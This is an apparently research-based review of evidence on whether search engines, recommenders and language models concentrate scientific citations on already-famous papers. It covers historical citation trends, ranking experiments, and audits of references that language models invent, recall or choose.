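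Concentration was already growing in 1970, the first year of Varga's data, so online search can't have started it. Despite what their title suggests, Larivière and colleagues also found that citations in medicine and the natural sciences became more concentrated from the 1960s until about 1990.

The two studies differ mainly on what happened next. Varga found that concentration dropped in the mid-1990s to its level of a decade earlier, then returned to its previous trend by the mid-2000s. The drop occurred mostly in biology, especially in fields close to biochemistry and genetics, and Varga suggests that the Human Genome Project and cheaper gene sequencing may have temporarily widened research there. Larivière and colleagues' data end in 2005, just as concentration was returning to its earlier trend, so some of the spread in citations they found in medicine may have been temporary.

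Papers also became less likely to move up or down the citation rankings. Varga compared papers' rankings two years after publication, when citations usually peak, with their rankings later on. Over the decades, the early rankings became a better guide to the later ones. A paper that few people noticed at first therefore had less chance of catching up, even though it was more likely to receive a few citations.

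### Older references

Evans found that authors cited newer work when more back issues were online, but citations overall have shifted toward older work. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (Verstak, Acharya and colleagues, 2014), a study by the Google Scholar team, found that the share of citations going to articles at least ten years old rose from 28% in 1990 to 36% in 2013, with about twice as much of the rise coming after 2002 as before. In medicine the share rose from about 25% to 33%, while in engineering and chemistry it barely changed.

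This increase is surprising because the number of articles published each year nearly tripled over the period, giving authors far more recent work to cite. Verstak and colleagues think that relevance ranking and the digitisation of old journals outweighed this growth by making old articles as easy to find as new ones. Google has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the trend itself is not in doubt. *Back to the past* (Martín-Martín, Orduna-Malea and colleagues, 2016) found a similar pattern between 2003 and 2013 using data from a different company.

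Google cannot have started this trend either. In a letter to *Science* in January 2009, Larivière and colleagues reported that the average age of references had been rising since the mid-1960s. Between 1955 and 2004, the median age rose from 4.5 years to more than 7 in science and engineering, and from 4.5 to 5.5 in medicine.

The letter also suggested why Evans found the opposite. In nuclear physics and astrophysics, which were among the first fields to go online, references became newer for some years in the 1990s and then older again from 2000, so Evans may have measured a temporary effect. Default sorting could have contributed, because traditional databases listed the newest articles first, whereas Google Scholar sorts by relevance and gives heavy weight to citations. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

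Older references also don't necessarily mean narrower citation, because the average age of references can rise whether citations spread out or become more concentrated. Verstak and colleagues believe that search helps people find good articles that had been forgotten, which would spread citations over more old papers. Martín-Martín and colleagues suspect that Google Scholar leads people to famous old papers, because it favours highly cited work and users seldom look past the first page of results. That would concentrate citations on classics.

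### Persistent canons

*The Gerontocratization of Science* (Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on which old papers benefit. It tracks citations from 1980 to 2019 in 16 areas, including neuroscience, molecular physics and criminology. As in Varga's study, the share of papers without a citation after two years fell steadily. But citation inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, rose in every area, and the list of the 50 most cited papers changed less and less from year to year.

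They also examined an "elite", the smallest group of papers that together receive 80% of a year's citations. This group shrank as a share of the literature, and the average age of its papers increased by almost five years in nearly every area. Authors became increasingly likely to cite elite papers together, compared with other pairs. This is a sign of homogenization as well as concentration, because reference lists overlap when they contain the same classics.

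The shrinking elite that Houssard and colleagues found seems to contradict Larivière and colleagues, who found that it took a growing share of papers to reach 80% of citations. The results probably differ partly because Larivière and colleagues counted only citations within two years of publication. Houssard and colleagues counted citations to papers of every age, so their result includes 30-year-old classics that still collect hundreds of citations a year.

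*The Impact of the MAST Data Archive* (2025) examined astronomy papers that used data from space telescopes. The most cited 10% received half the citations, while the least cited 50% received a tenth. Citations to the very top papers were still accelerating, in some cases decades after publication. These figures cover one literature at one point in time, so they can't show whether citations in astronomy have become more concentrated, but they show why new papers struggle to displace old ones at the top.

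Publishing online without a journal does not seem to spread citations more evenly. *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* found that citations were more unequal among preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, than among journal articles in every subject category it compared. Search may not be the reason, because journals reject many weak papers that remain on preprint servers, and this alone would make citations to preprints more unequal.

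### Authors and countries

The most cited scientists have also received a growing share of citations. Mathias Wullum Nielsen and Jens Peter Andersen studied 26 million articles by 4 million authors in 118 natural and medical disciplines, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Research literature increasingly dominated by a few 'elite researchers'*. Times Higher Education's *Elite scientists increase stranglehold on academic publishing* (2021) reports that the most cited 1% of authors received 14% of citations in 2000 and 21% in 2015.

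Citations could become more concentrated among scientists without any change in what people read. If the head of a large laboratory is named on 20 papers a year instead of 10, and each paper is cited as often as before, that scientist's citations double, but citations are no more concentrated among papers. Teams did grow over the period. Aarhus University's *21 per cent of all citations go to the elite* lists larger teams among the possible causes, along with big data and better measurement, but says the link needs further research.

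Comparisons between countries better separate the attention papers receive from their content. *Leading countries in global science increasingly receive more citations than other countries* (Gomez, Herman and Parigi, 2022) compared citations with the wording of abstracts in nearly 20 million papers. Countries that were already the most active in research increasingly received more citations than the similarity in wording would predict. Differences in subject matter are less likely to explain this gap, but some of it may reflect better work, since papers with similar wording can differ in quality.

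### What could have caused the trends

The number of papers has grown for as long as citations have been concentrating. Houssard and colleagues built a simulation to find out whether growth would be enough on its own. In each simulated year, new papers choose their references by a fixed rule:

1. With a probability of 80%, a reference goes to a paper that already has citations, with better-cited papers favoured much as in Price's model.
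2. With a probability of 20%, it goes to a randomly chosen paper from the last two years that nobody has cited yet.
3. A paper that remains uncited for longer than that drops out.

In the model, which has no search engine and treats all papers as equally good, citations became more concentrated and the top papers kept their places for longer when the number of papers grew faster. With more new papers each year, each one gets too few early citations to catch up with papers that are already well known. Among the real disciplines, the Gini coefficient also tended to rise more in those that grew faster.

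Growth could therefore produce at least some of the concentration even without recommenders. Houssard and colleagues do not estimate how much of the real trend growth explains. They also fixed the share of references going to already cited papers at 80%, whereas in their data it rose slowly. Search engines may have contributed to that rise, but the researchers did not test this.

The rise in the share of papers with a few citations fits online search better, because it began in the mid-1990s, when electronic publishing was spreading. But reference lists were also getting longer, and Varga notes that scientists were putting their names on more papers, which gave them more chances to cite themselves. Concentration at the top had already been rising for 25 years when journals went online, and its later rise looks much like a continuation, though recommenders may have added to it, as Varga suspects.

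Evans's study is the only one of these that relates concentration to the online availability of particular journals, but its design has weaknesses too. Publishers chose which journals to put online and how many back issues to digitise. If they digitised journals more fully as the journals' best-known articles became more famous, the effect of fame would appear in the regressions as an effect of online access. The regressions also controlled for time with a straight-line trend, which can't account for a sudden change that affected all journals around 2000.

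None of these studies recorded how authors found their references. Search could have concentrated citations, or it could have slowed a concentration that the growth of the literature would have caused, and citation totals might look much the same in either case. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need cases in which a paper becomes more prominent for reasons unrelated to its age, quality or fame.

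## Does showing a paper more prominently make people cite it?

Several experiments and a few accidents have given some papers more exposure than others for reasons unrelated to their quality, which helps show whether readers cite a paper because it is displayed prominently. A feedback loop also requires tools to display papers more prominently when they already have citations, and most of the evidence on this concerns Google Scholar.

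### How Google Scholar ranks papers

Google has said only that Scholar's ranking weighs an article's full text, its author, where it was published and how often other works have cited it. Beel and Gipp (2009), in *Google Scholar's Ranking Algorithm*, tried to infer the weights from search results. They wrote a program that sent queries to Scholar and recorded the position and citation count of every result, up to Scholar's limit of 1,000 per query.

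In November 2008, Beel and Gipp ran 2,100 queries using one, two or three words from an academic word list. Half searched the full text of papers and half only the titles. Random word pairs rarely occur in titles, so only 1,561 queries were usable. These returned about 1.36 million results. In the full-text searches, papers with more than 1,000 citations made up 0.8% of all results but 16.7% of those ranked first. Papers with no citations made up 23.3% of all results and 10.8% of those ranked first.

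Beel and Gipp found a relationship between citations and position on average, but when they graphed each query separately, most queries of two or three words showed none. Real phrases such as "total quality management" showed a relationship more often than random combinations of words did. If citation counts matter less in specific searches, the loop is weaker in the same searches that Fortunato and colleagues expected to help obscure pages.

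Results with the search term in their title also tended to rank higher. In the pilot, 86% of the top ten results had the term in their title, compared with 26% of the last ten. A match with an author's name could put an irrelevant result first. The top result for "white LED" was a history of the Federalists by Leonard Dupee White.

In another paper, Beel and Gipp found that Google Scholar results ranked first dated from 1992 on average, and those ranked 500th from 1995. They attributed this to citation counts, since older papers have had longer to collect citations. In their pilot study, they had suggested that Google Scholar favoured recent papers to offset the Matthew effect, but that was a guess based on ten queries.

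These are correlations, so a high rank could in principle have led to the citations. But Google Scholar was only four years old in 2008, so papers with more than 1,000 citations had probably received most of them for other reasons. Google also confirms that Scholar uses citation counts in its ranking.

The figures are 18 years old and hard for outsiders to update. According to *Google Scholar – Platforming the scholarly economy*, Scholar's design makes it hard to analyse systematically, and trade secrecy protects its ranking. Google mentioned new AI features when Scholar turned 20 in 2024, and these may weigh citations differently from the 2008 keyword search. Like Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar favours highly cited papers.

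### First place by accident

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organisation that publishes economists' working papers, emails out a weekly list of new ones. The order is effectively random, so the paper at the top should be no better on average than the rest. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2015) found in *It's Good to Be First* that readers were still about 30% more likely to view, download and later cite the top paper. They think busy readers skim the first few entries and stop. Since views and citations rose by about the same proportion, the extra readers seem to have cited the paper about as often as its other readers did.

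This effect is weaker than the invented 70:30 split in the earlier example of two papers with 11 and 10 citations. A 30% advantage corresponds to a split of about 57:43, which would leave the papers with about 68 and 53 citations after another 100 citations, instead of 81 and 40. But the email makes a paper more prominent for only one week, whereas a search engine can put the same paper first every day for years.

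Physicists see a similar list on arXiv, the repository where they post papers before journal publication. It announces new papers every weekday, roughly in order of submission. Each entry includes the whole abstract, so readers have to scroll to see anything below the second entry. A paper keeps its position for one day, and that position isn't visible in later searches. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) compared citation counts from 2008 across list positions for about 45,000 papers announced between 2002 and 2004.

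Authors can influence this list, unlike the NBER's. Papers submitted just after the 4 p.m. deadline go to the top of the next day's announcement, and many astrophysicists time their submissions to get there. Papers submitted in the first ten minutes had a median of 20 citations, against 9 for those submitted after the first half-hour, so authors seem to have known which of their papers were good. To separate this self-promotion from the effect of visibility, Haque and Ginsparg looked at papers that came first by accident, which could happen when few people submitted early or an administrator removed a paper from the top.

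| Field | Papers per day | Extra citations, all papers in first place | Extra citations, accidental first place | Extra downloads, accidental first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 30 | 83% | 44% | 53% |
| High-energy theory | 13 | 50% | 38% | 44% |
| High-energy phenomenology | 16 | 100% | 71% | 46% |

The percentages compare medians with those of papers lower in the list, and the downloads cover the first 10 to 25 days. Papers that came first by accident gained less than first-place papers in general, so ignoring self-promotion would overstate the effect of position. Their gain was still large for a single day at the top. Haque and Ginsparg suggest that the extra readers produced a few early citations, which then attracted others.

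The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The 71% in phenomenology, the branch of particle theory closest to experiment, comes from a median of 12 citations against 7, so a change of one citation in either median would change the percentage considerably. In astrophysics, only 147 papers came first by accident. The larger group of papers that reached the top three places without being submitted early had a median of 12 citations, compared with 9 for papers in tenth place or lower.

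Time zones could also have produced some of the pattern. The deadline falls in the middle of the night in East Asia, so Asian papers tend to appear in the middle of the list, and they receive about 30% fewer citations than European and North American papers. *Last but not Least* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2010) therefore compared papers from the same region. Geography did not fully explain the effect, but the effect was clearer in some groups than in others. European phenomenology papers had a median of 12 citations in accidental first place and 6 in the middle of the list, and North American ones had medians of 14 and 8. In high-energy theory, the medians were 12 and 8 for European papers, 12 and 11 for North American papers, and 8 in both positions for Asian papers.

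The follow-up also found that papers at the very end of the list did better than those in the middle. One possible reason is that nearly a fifth of web readers in these two fields used a page that shows the list in reverse order. Other readers may also pay more attention again as they near the end. Both explanations fit the idea that papers are cited more when they get more attention.

### Paying a recommender to show a paper

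TrendMD is a recommender that places links to related articles on publishers' websites. Publishers can pay to have their articles shown on other journals' pages. Kudlow, Brown and Eysenbach (2021), in *Citation Advantage of Promoted Articles in a Cross-Publisher Distribution Platform*, used it for a randomised trial with 3,200 recent articles from 64 journals in eight subject areas. They paid TrendMD $9,600 to promote half the articles, chosen at random, for six months in 2018. This bought 96,000 clicks, an average of 60 per promoted article.

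| Time since promotion began | Mean citations, promoted | Mean citations, control | Lead of promoted articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.04 | 0.86 | 21% |
| 6 months | 6.18 | 5.12 | 21% |
| 12 months | 15.16 | 10.10 | 50% |
| 36 months | 48.05 | 37.53 | 28% |

*The citation advantage of promoted articles in a cross-publisher distribution platform* (Kudlow, Dziadyk and colleagues, 2020) had already reported the 12-month results. At three years, the promoted articles' lead was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 17 additional citations per article.

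This result calls for caution. Two of the 2021 paper's three authors co-founded TrendMD, the third works there, and they did not register the trial in advance. By chance, the promoted articles also had slightly more citations than the control articles before the trial began. The gap was largest in health and medicine, where the promoted articles averaged 3.1 citations and the control articles 1.9. Health and medicine also contributed almost half of the overall gain at three years.

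In the other seven subjects, the two groups started almost level, at 0.75 and 0.71 citations, and the promoted articles finished with 36.4 citations, compared with 29.7 for the others, a lead of 22%. So the uneven start probably inflated the overall result but does not explain all of it. No single subject showed a statistically significant gain, though the trial was too small to expect one.

The gain is also surprisingly large for 60 clicks, at about one additional citation for every six. Kurtz and colleagues, in a study that Haque and Ginsparg mention, estimated about twenty reads per citation in an astronomy database. The fields and methods differ, but the clicks alone may not account for the gain. Some authors could have found the articles in the reference lists of papers by people who had clicked.

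The promoted articles kept gaining citations faster than the control articles long after promotion ended, but a rough test suggests the effect was weaker than cumulative advantage in its simplest form would predict. Between 12 and 36 months, the promoted articles gained 32.9 citations on average and the control articles 27.4, a difference of 20%. If new citations had arrived in proportion to existing ones, as Price's rule predicts, the difference would have been about 46%. Publication delays could also explain some of the later difference, since an author who clicked on a link in 2018 might not publish until 2020.

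### When exposure does not lead to citations

Trials of social media promotion have produced weaker results. Kudlow and colleagues describe two rigorous randomised trials in which promotion did not increase page views. Those trials provide little evidence about whether readers cite what they see, because the promotion did not bring in more readers. Other researchers increased page views with more intensive campaigns.

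Luc and colleagues (2021) reported that tweeting about papers also increased citations. But Kudlow and colleagues point out that the papers listed in that trial may not match its description of how the researchers chose them, and Phil Davis, who writes for The Scholarly Kitchen, found no citation benefit when he reanalysed the trial. His article there, *Fill in the Blank Leads to More Citations* (2022), also criticises a Twitter study published in a leading medical journal. After obtaining the data, Davis reported evidence of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. These trials therefore provide no reliable evidence that tweeting about a paper gets it cited.

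Free access can bring in readers without adding citations. Observational studies find that open-access articles receive 50% to 200% more citations than articles behind a paywall. Davis and colleagues tested whether free access causes this difference by making randomly chosen articles in eleven journals free to read. People downloaded the free articles more but did not cite them more a year later, and Davis found no citation gain after three years either. The most likely explanation is that most people who write papers already had access through their universities, so the extra readers were mainly people who do not publish. As on arXiv, self-selection may explain much of the difference in the observational studies, because prominent authors are more likely to pay for open access.

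Newspapers may reach more of the researchers who would cite a paper. Haque and Ginsparg describe a natural experiment by Phillips and colleagues (1991), in which a strike stopped a newspaper's distribution while its journalists kept writing. Research papers covered when the newspaper was distributed normally received additional citations, but those covered during the strike did not. Journalists chose the papers in both cases, so their ability to pick important research can't explain the difference.

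Wikipedia can influence researchers too. Neil Thompson and Douglas Hanley commissioned new Wikipedia articles on scientific topics and published a random half of them. The wording of later scientific papers moved closer to the published articles than to the unpublished ones. This is good evidence that scientists use what they find on Wikipedia, although it measures similarity in wording rather than citations.

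Together, the trials suggest that exposure increases citations when it reaches people looking for research in their own field. That describes most readers of the NBER's email, arXiv's list and TrendMD's links, and most users of literature search engines.

### The launch of Google Scholar

Individual papers can gain citations from exposure even if a new tool hardly changes the overall pattern of citations. *The role of online search platforms in scientific diffusion* (Drivas, 2024) examines a whole tool, Google Scholar, by comparing citations to old papers before and after the tool launched in late 2004.

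Drivas explains on the LSE Impact Blog (2025) that the study matched the old papers, from the 1950s and 1960s, with newer papers that had similar citation records before the launch. Citations to a paper usually rise to a peak and then decline, so Drivas ran separate comparisons with papers from the early and late 1980s to check that the papers' age did not drive the result. The study uses the logic of difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes over time in two groups. If an old paper goes from 5 citations a year to 8, and its newer match from 5 to 6, the old paper has gained two more citations a year than expected.

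Citations to the old papers rose after the launch. They also came more often from outside the papers' own broad fields, while the results within fields were mixed. Other researchers have found that scientists now combine ideas from distant fields less than they used to, but Drivas concludes that online search platforms "are not the culprits". However, citations can come from more fields and still be concentrated on fewer papers, for example if biologists, economists and engineers all start citing the same famous statistics paper from 1958.

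The comparison has two weaknesses. Scholar made the newer papers easier to find too, so the method measures only how much more the old papers gained, not any benefit both groups shared. Publishers also did most of their mass digitisation of old journals in the mid-2000s, according to a 2014 post on The Scholarly Kitchen, and this would have helped papers from the 1950s more than papers from the 1980s. Matching on earlier citations does not remove that difference, so Scholar may have caused only part of the old papers' extra gain.

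### The full loop

None of these experiments follows a recommender over several years through the whole loop, in which promoted papers gain citations and are then promoted more because of them. The TrendMD trial comes closest, because it used a working recommender and counted citations for three years. But promotion stopped after six months, and TrendMD chose where to show links based on shared keywords and readers' behaviour, so gaining citations did not earn an article a better place. Citations also do not affect the order of the NBER's email or arXiv's daily list.

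The trials also measured how promoted papers fared, not how concentrated citations were across a literature. An author who discovers a paper through a link may add it to the reference list or replace another paper with it, and these choices affect other papers' share of citations differently. Kudlow and colleagues chose the papers to promote at random, not because they were already well cited.

For a direct test, experimenters could give separate groups of researchers search tools with different ranking rules and let each tool update its ranking as its group published new papers. After several years, they could compare the groups on citation concentration and reference overlap. They would need groups that seldom cite one another, which are hard to find within a field, and a search company willing to give some users a different ranking for years.

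## Which papers do language models cite when asked for references?

A language model can write a reference list without searching, because it retains information about many papers from its training text. Researchers have used this to study which works models cite when no search engine is ranking the results. The real papers that models list tend to be much more highly cited than the ones human authors choose, but models cite an author's colleagues far less often than the author does.

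### Why models remember famous papers

During training, a model predicts the next piece of a text, and it learns frequently repeated strings more reliably than rare ones. The title of a famous paper may appear in thousands of reference lists, as well as in blog posts and online discussions. If a model has learned a paper's details only partly, it tends to fill the gaps with something plausible. In a marketing example from Niimi (2025), *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 combined authors, part of a title and a journal from different real sources into a reference to a paper that does not exist.

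Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 topics in computer science to test how closely the accuracy of its references tracks how well known the papers are. Of the 100 references, 15 were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had errors in details such as the journal, and 17 matched no real paper. Among the real papers, accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count. Above about 1,200 citations, GPT-4.1 reproduced references almost word for word. That threshold is rough because it comes from one model and one field, and citation counts only approximate how often a paper appears in the training text.

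Checking references for accuracy can therefore favour famous works. If an author deletes the invented references, those that remain will mostly be well known, even if the model also tried to name obscure papers.

### Reference lists written from memory

In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of 10,000 papers published between 1999 and 2021, and asked it for as many references as each paper had. About 43% of the 275,000 references it produced matched a real work. Of these, about 90% were among the most cited 10% in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%. Among the papers' own references, the share in the top 1% was less than half as large.

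GPT-4o's failure to recall obscure papers does not seem to explain the whole difference in citation counts. If GPT-4o had reproduced the human lists and missed only the less cited works, its real references would have had about as many citations as the most cited references in those lists. Algaba and colleagues compared the two, using the same number of references for each paper, and GPT-4o's references still had more citations.

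The references were usually on topic, with titles about as similar to the paper's subject as those of the human references. But only 8.8% of GPT-4o's real references appeared in the paper's own list. GPT-4o also favoured works with short titles and one to three authors. Algaba and colleagues expected this, because longer titles and author lists are harder to learn and reproduce without mistakes.

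About 29% of the real references overlapped between GPT-4o's lists for different papers. Human authors also share references, so this overlap is weak evidence of homogenization without a human baseline.

Reference lists generated by a language model are hard to tell from human ones by their citation links alone. Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, trained software to distinguish GPT-4o's lists from human ones. When it used only the pattern of citations among the listed papers, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Information about the content of the titles raised this to 83%, and a more powerful method reached 93%. When they repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model from Anthropic, content was again much more useful than links for identifying the model's lists.

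Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had better recall. It failed to name a single real work for about 1% of the papers, while GPT-4o failed for about 8%. Better recall could help obscure papers get cited, but an audit of ten models suggests that it does not always do so.

In the audit *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked language models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models produced 69,557 references, of which 40,529 matched real works. The median citation count of the real works ranged from 359 to 1,132 depending on the model, while the medians for the four fields were between 50 and 100. However, the prompts asked for "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references, so a good librarian would also have named highly cited papers. The gap in citation counts between the models and the fields is therefore weak evidence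 of bias. Comparisons between models are more useful because they all received the same prompts.

| Model | Invented or unverified references | Median citations of real references |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 743 |
| GPT-5-mini, its successor | 11% | 1,036 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 49% | 743 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, its successor | 57% | 362 |

In both pairs, the model that invented fewer references also cited more famous works. GPT-5-mini gave fewer than half as many references as GPT-4o-mini, so it may have avoided inventions by listing only papers it had memorized well. If so, developers who reduce invented references may also make citations more concentrated. But the newer model invented fewer references in only one of the two pairs, so we can't predict from these results how the latest models behave.

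Naser also suggests keeping only the references that several models give independently. Of the titles named by at least three models, 95.6% were real, compared with 16.5% of those named by only one. This is a useful check against invented references, but it would also discard any real but obscure paper that only one model names.

Most pairs of models shared 15% to 25% of all the titles that either one produced. For GPT-5-mini and the smaller GPT-5-nano, the figure was 54%. The totals include invented titles, which rarely match, so the overlap among real references is probably higher.

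### Filling gaps in new papers

Authors often need a source for a particular sentence rather than a reading list. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, tested six models on this task using 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. They removed each sentence that contained citations and asked the models to write a replacement citing the same number of works. The removed sentences contained 132,913 citations in total, counting one for each work a sentence cited.

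The models were given the sentences before and after the missing references, the section heading, and the paper's title, venue and year. All the papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised these references. The six models were OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3.2. Several were already old or small when the study came out, and newer models now exist.

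Another language model labelled each citation as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or just mentioning it. A contrasting citation might dispute a finding or name a rival method that the new paper improves on.

| Measure | Human authors | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 21% | 20% to 41% |
| Contrasting citations | 19% | 11% to 17% |
| Citations to the authors' own work or direct collaborators | 7% to 10% | 0.5% to 1.6% |
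| Average distance between citing and cited authors in the co-author network | 3.40 steps | 3.65 to 3.89 steps |

The bias towards famous work was strongest in supporting citations, where the models cited works with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the works human authors used for the same purpose. The difference was much smaller in contrasting citations, and two models cited less famous works than the human authors did. The models found different numbers of real works, which could have distorted the comparison, but the pattern held when Liu and colleagues used only the gaps that every model had filled with at least one real work.

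The age gap was largest in contrasting citations, for which the models chose works 1.6 to 3.3 years older than those the human authors chose. Researchers in this field usually contrast their work with recent papers, on average a little over two years old. A model working from memory cannot cite papers that appeared after its training, so part of this gap is unavoidable. But even among works from before 2024, the gap was 0.4 to 1.0 years larger for contrasting citations than for the others.

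In the study by Algaba and colleagues, the real references GPT-4o suggested had the same median publication year as those chosen by humans. This result probably differs from the others because the papers studied dated from 2021 or earlier, so GPT-4o's training text covered most of what their authors could have cited. Models are more likely to suggest outdated work to an author writing about a fast-moving subject today.

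### Fewer critical citations

The models often replaced criticism with support. For example, one author had cited a study showing that language models fail to use "theory of mind", an understanding of what others think, when making decisions. GPT-5.1 filled the gap by writing that language models can show abilities resembling theory of mind, and cited a different paper in support. Across the six models, 13% to 31% of contrasting sentences became supporting ones, while only 4% to 8% changed the other way.

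The neighbouring sentences alone may not give a model enough information to identify that the author disagreed with earlier work. This could explain many of the mismatches, but not why supporting citations became more common in five of the six models. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the full paragraph and the abstract for a sample of 600 gaps, the share of contrasting citations stayed at 10% to 11%.

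The language model that assigned these labels agreed with the majority of three human annotators on only 73% of a sample of 90 sentences. But the annotators found the same shift when they compared 77 of the original sentences with GPT-5.1's replacements. The contrasting share fell from 26% to 18%, and the supporting share rose from 37% to 55%.

A model could therefore cite as many works as the human author and still narrow the range of viewpoints by leaving out works that disagree with the paper's argument.

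### Beyond the author's circle

Liu and colleagues measured social distance with a network of 2.1 million researchers, linking those who had written papers together. An author is zero steps from their own work and one step from a co-author's. Human authors cited work within one step in 7% to 10% of citation slots, most often to support a claim, while no model exceeded 1.6%. However, Liu and colleagues could place only about a quarter of the human citations in the network, which omits many researchers who have published little.

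The prompts also left out the authors' names, so the models could not directly identify the authors' colleagues. A human ghostwriter with the same information would probably have cited those colleagues less too. But missing names are not the whole explanation, because Algaba and colleagues included the names and GPT-4o still cited the authors' own work less than the authors had.

Authors may cite their colleagues because they know the work well or because they know the people. Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, found that human authors were 2.5 times as likely to cite a direct collaborator as the best AI systems for ranking search results were. In a relevance test, only 51% of the human citations were at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% to 88% for the strongest AI systems. The test favours those systems because they are built to rank papers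 by relevance, but the result suggests authors could drop some citations to colleagues without much loss.

Using a language model to find references can broaden citations beyond an author's circle and still concentrate them on fewer papers. Suppose five teams each cite two papers by their own colleagues, so that ten citations go to ten different papers. If a model replaces these with the two best-known papers in the field, every team cites work from outside its circle, but all ten citations go to the same two papers. Concentration, measured by HHI, rises from 0.10 to 0.50, and the teams' reference lists become more alike. The teams' bias towards their own colleagues had spread citations across the literature because different teams have different colleagues.

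A model can still help an individual author by pointing out relevant work that nobody in the author's circle knows. It is unclear whether models widen the range of cited authors in other ways. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes earlier studies in which models' recommendations were less biased by gender, ethnicity and country than actual citations, but Mobini and colleagues point to other audits that found disparities between such groups.

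### When models can search

Many assistants now search before they answer. "Deep research" agents search repeatedly, read what they find and write a report with citations. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa list a dozen such tools, including versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. Search can give a model recent papers and details it did not retain from training, but there is little direct evidence on whether it reduces the bias towards famous work.

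Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 live web search for 599 gaps, chosen so that a third of the human citations were contrasting. With search, only 10.2% of GPT-5.1's citations were contrasting, about the same as the 10.9% without it. They conclude that the differences between models and human authors arise when the model writes, not because it lacks access to papers. That conclusion is reasonable for tone, but they did not measure the fame or age of the cited works, or their distance from the author, in this test. Search could well reduce the difference in age, for instance, because it gives the model access to papers published after its training.

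Sahu and colleagues built a deep research system that reads a whole paper, searches for related work and then follows the reference lists of what it finds. On a test set of 250 papers, it found over 80% of the works that the human authors had cited, while an ordinary database search found less than 20%. But following reference lists favours well-cited papers, and finding a paper doesn't mean that a model will cite it.

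The order of search results also affects what an agent reads. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a fixed set of documents for each question and changed only how the search tool ranked them. In one test, two fairly small models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, answered 200 questions from medical reviews. Each study had a score from −1 to 1 for the direction and strength of its evidence. The average score of the studies the agents read differed by 0.24 depending on which side's evidence was ranked first.

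The effect was larger in a publicly available deep research agent that worked on 36 debate questions. After it had read two documents, the difference between the two orders averaged 0.58. In 49% of runs, the overall verdict (for, against or neutral) of those two documents differed from that of the full set. Early reading also influenced later searches. Each pair of runs began with the same query, but by the fourth search, the queries differed in 64% of pairs.

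Real search engines do not sort papers by their conclusions, so these tests exaggerate the problem. The tests also did not measure citation counts. But if an engine ranks highly cited papers first, as Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar tend to, an agent might read those papers first and base its next queries on them. This would be a version of the ranking feedback loop inside a single literature search, though Xiao and colleagues did not test it.

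They did develop a statistical correction that estimates what the full set of documents supports from the few an agent has read. It reduced the effect of document order in the public agent by 87%. But it requires a known set of documents and a record of how likely the agent was to select each one, which people using commercial assistants don't have. *DeepTRACE*, an audit of commercial assistants including Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini, found that they also often gave one-sided, highly confident answers to debate questions.

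In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) use a small comparison to show how the choice of papers can change a whole review. They collected 280 papers on how food systems become more sustainable, using manual and AI searches. Two researchers chose the 31 most relevant, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 31. The two selections shared only six papers. Two random selections of that size would share 3.4 on average, so the agreement was barely better than chance.

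Claude then wrote a review from each selection, using the same prompt. The review based on its own selection was mainstream and politically neutral, while the one based on the researchers' selection was critical and focused more on power. The researchers had chosen more work from outside the dominant Western research community. Claude's review of their selection left out 11 of the 31 papers, so some narrowing occurred even after the papers were chosen.

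Lahlou and colleagues see the small overlap as an indirect sign that language models favour mainstream work. The difference between the reviews supports this better than the overlap does, because two selections can differ without either being mainstream. The two researchers also agreed only moderately with each other when they first rated the papers, so another pair might have chosen quite differently. A stronger test would give many models and several experts the same papers to choose from, as Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*

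## Do different language models choose the same papers from a given list?

A model that writes references from memory can only cite papers it recalls, and a model that searches depends on what the search engine ranks first. Alemohammad and colleagues removed both influences by giving every model the same lists of real papers, without indicating which were famous. The models still concentrated their citations, mostly on the same papers as one another.

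### The experiment

Alemohammad and colleagues collected 120 papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small AI model to imitate a larger one. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded obscure papers and classics. The researchers gave the models each paper's real title and abstract, with an invented author surname and a randomly assigned year. They withheld its publication venue and citation count.

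Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each completed the same 120 tasks:

1. The model received a panel of 30 papers, drawn at random from the 120.
2. It wrote a short literature review or a position piece on knowledge distillation.
3. It could cite at most ten papers, all from the panel.

The models nearly always used all ten places. They rarely invented a reference, and the researchers removed the few that they did invent.

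Each paper appeared in about 30 panels, so a model choosing at random would cite it about ten times. Some papers would still be cited more than others by chance. To measure this effect, the researchers repeated each task 150 times, picking the same number of papers at random from the same panel. In these random picks, the twelve most cited papers (the top tenth) received 15.6% of the citations.

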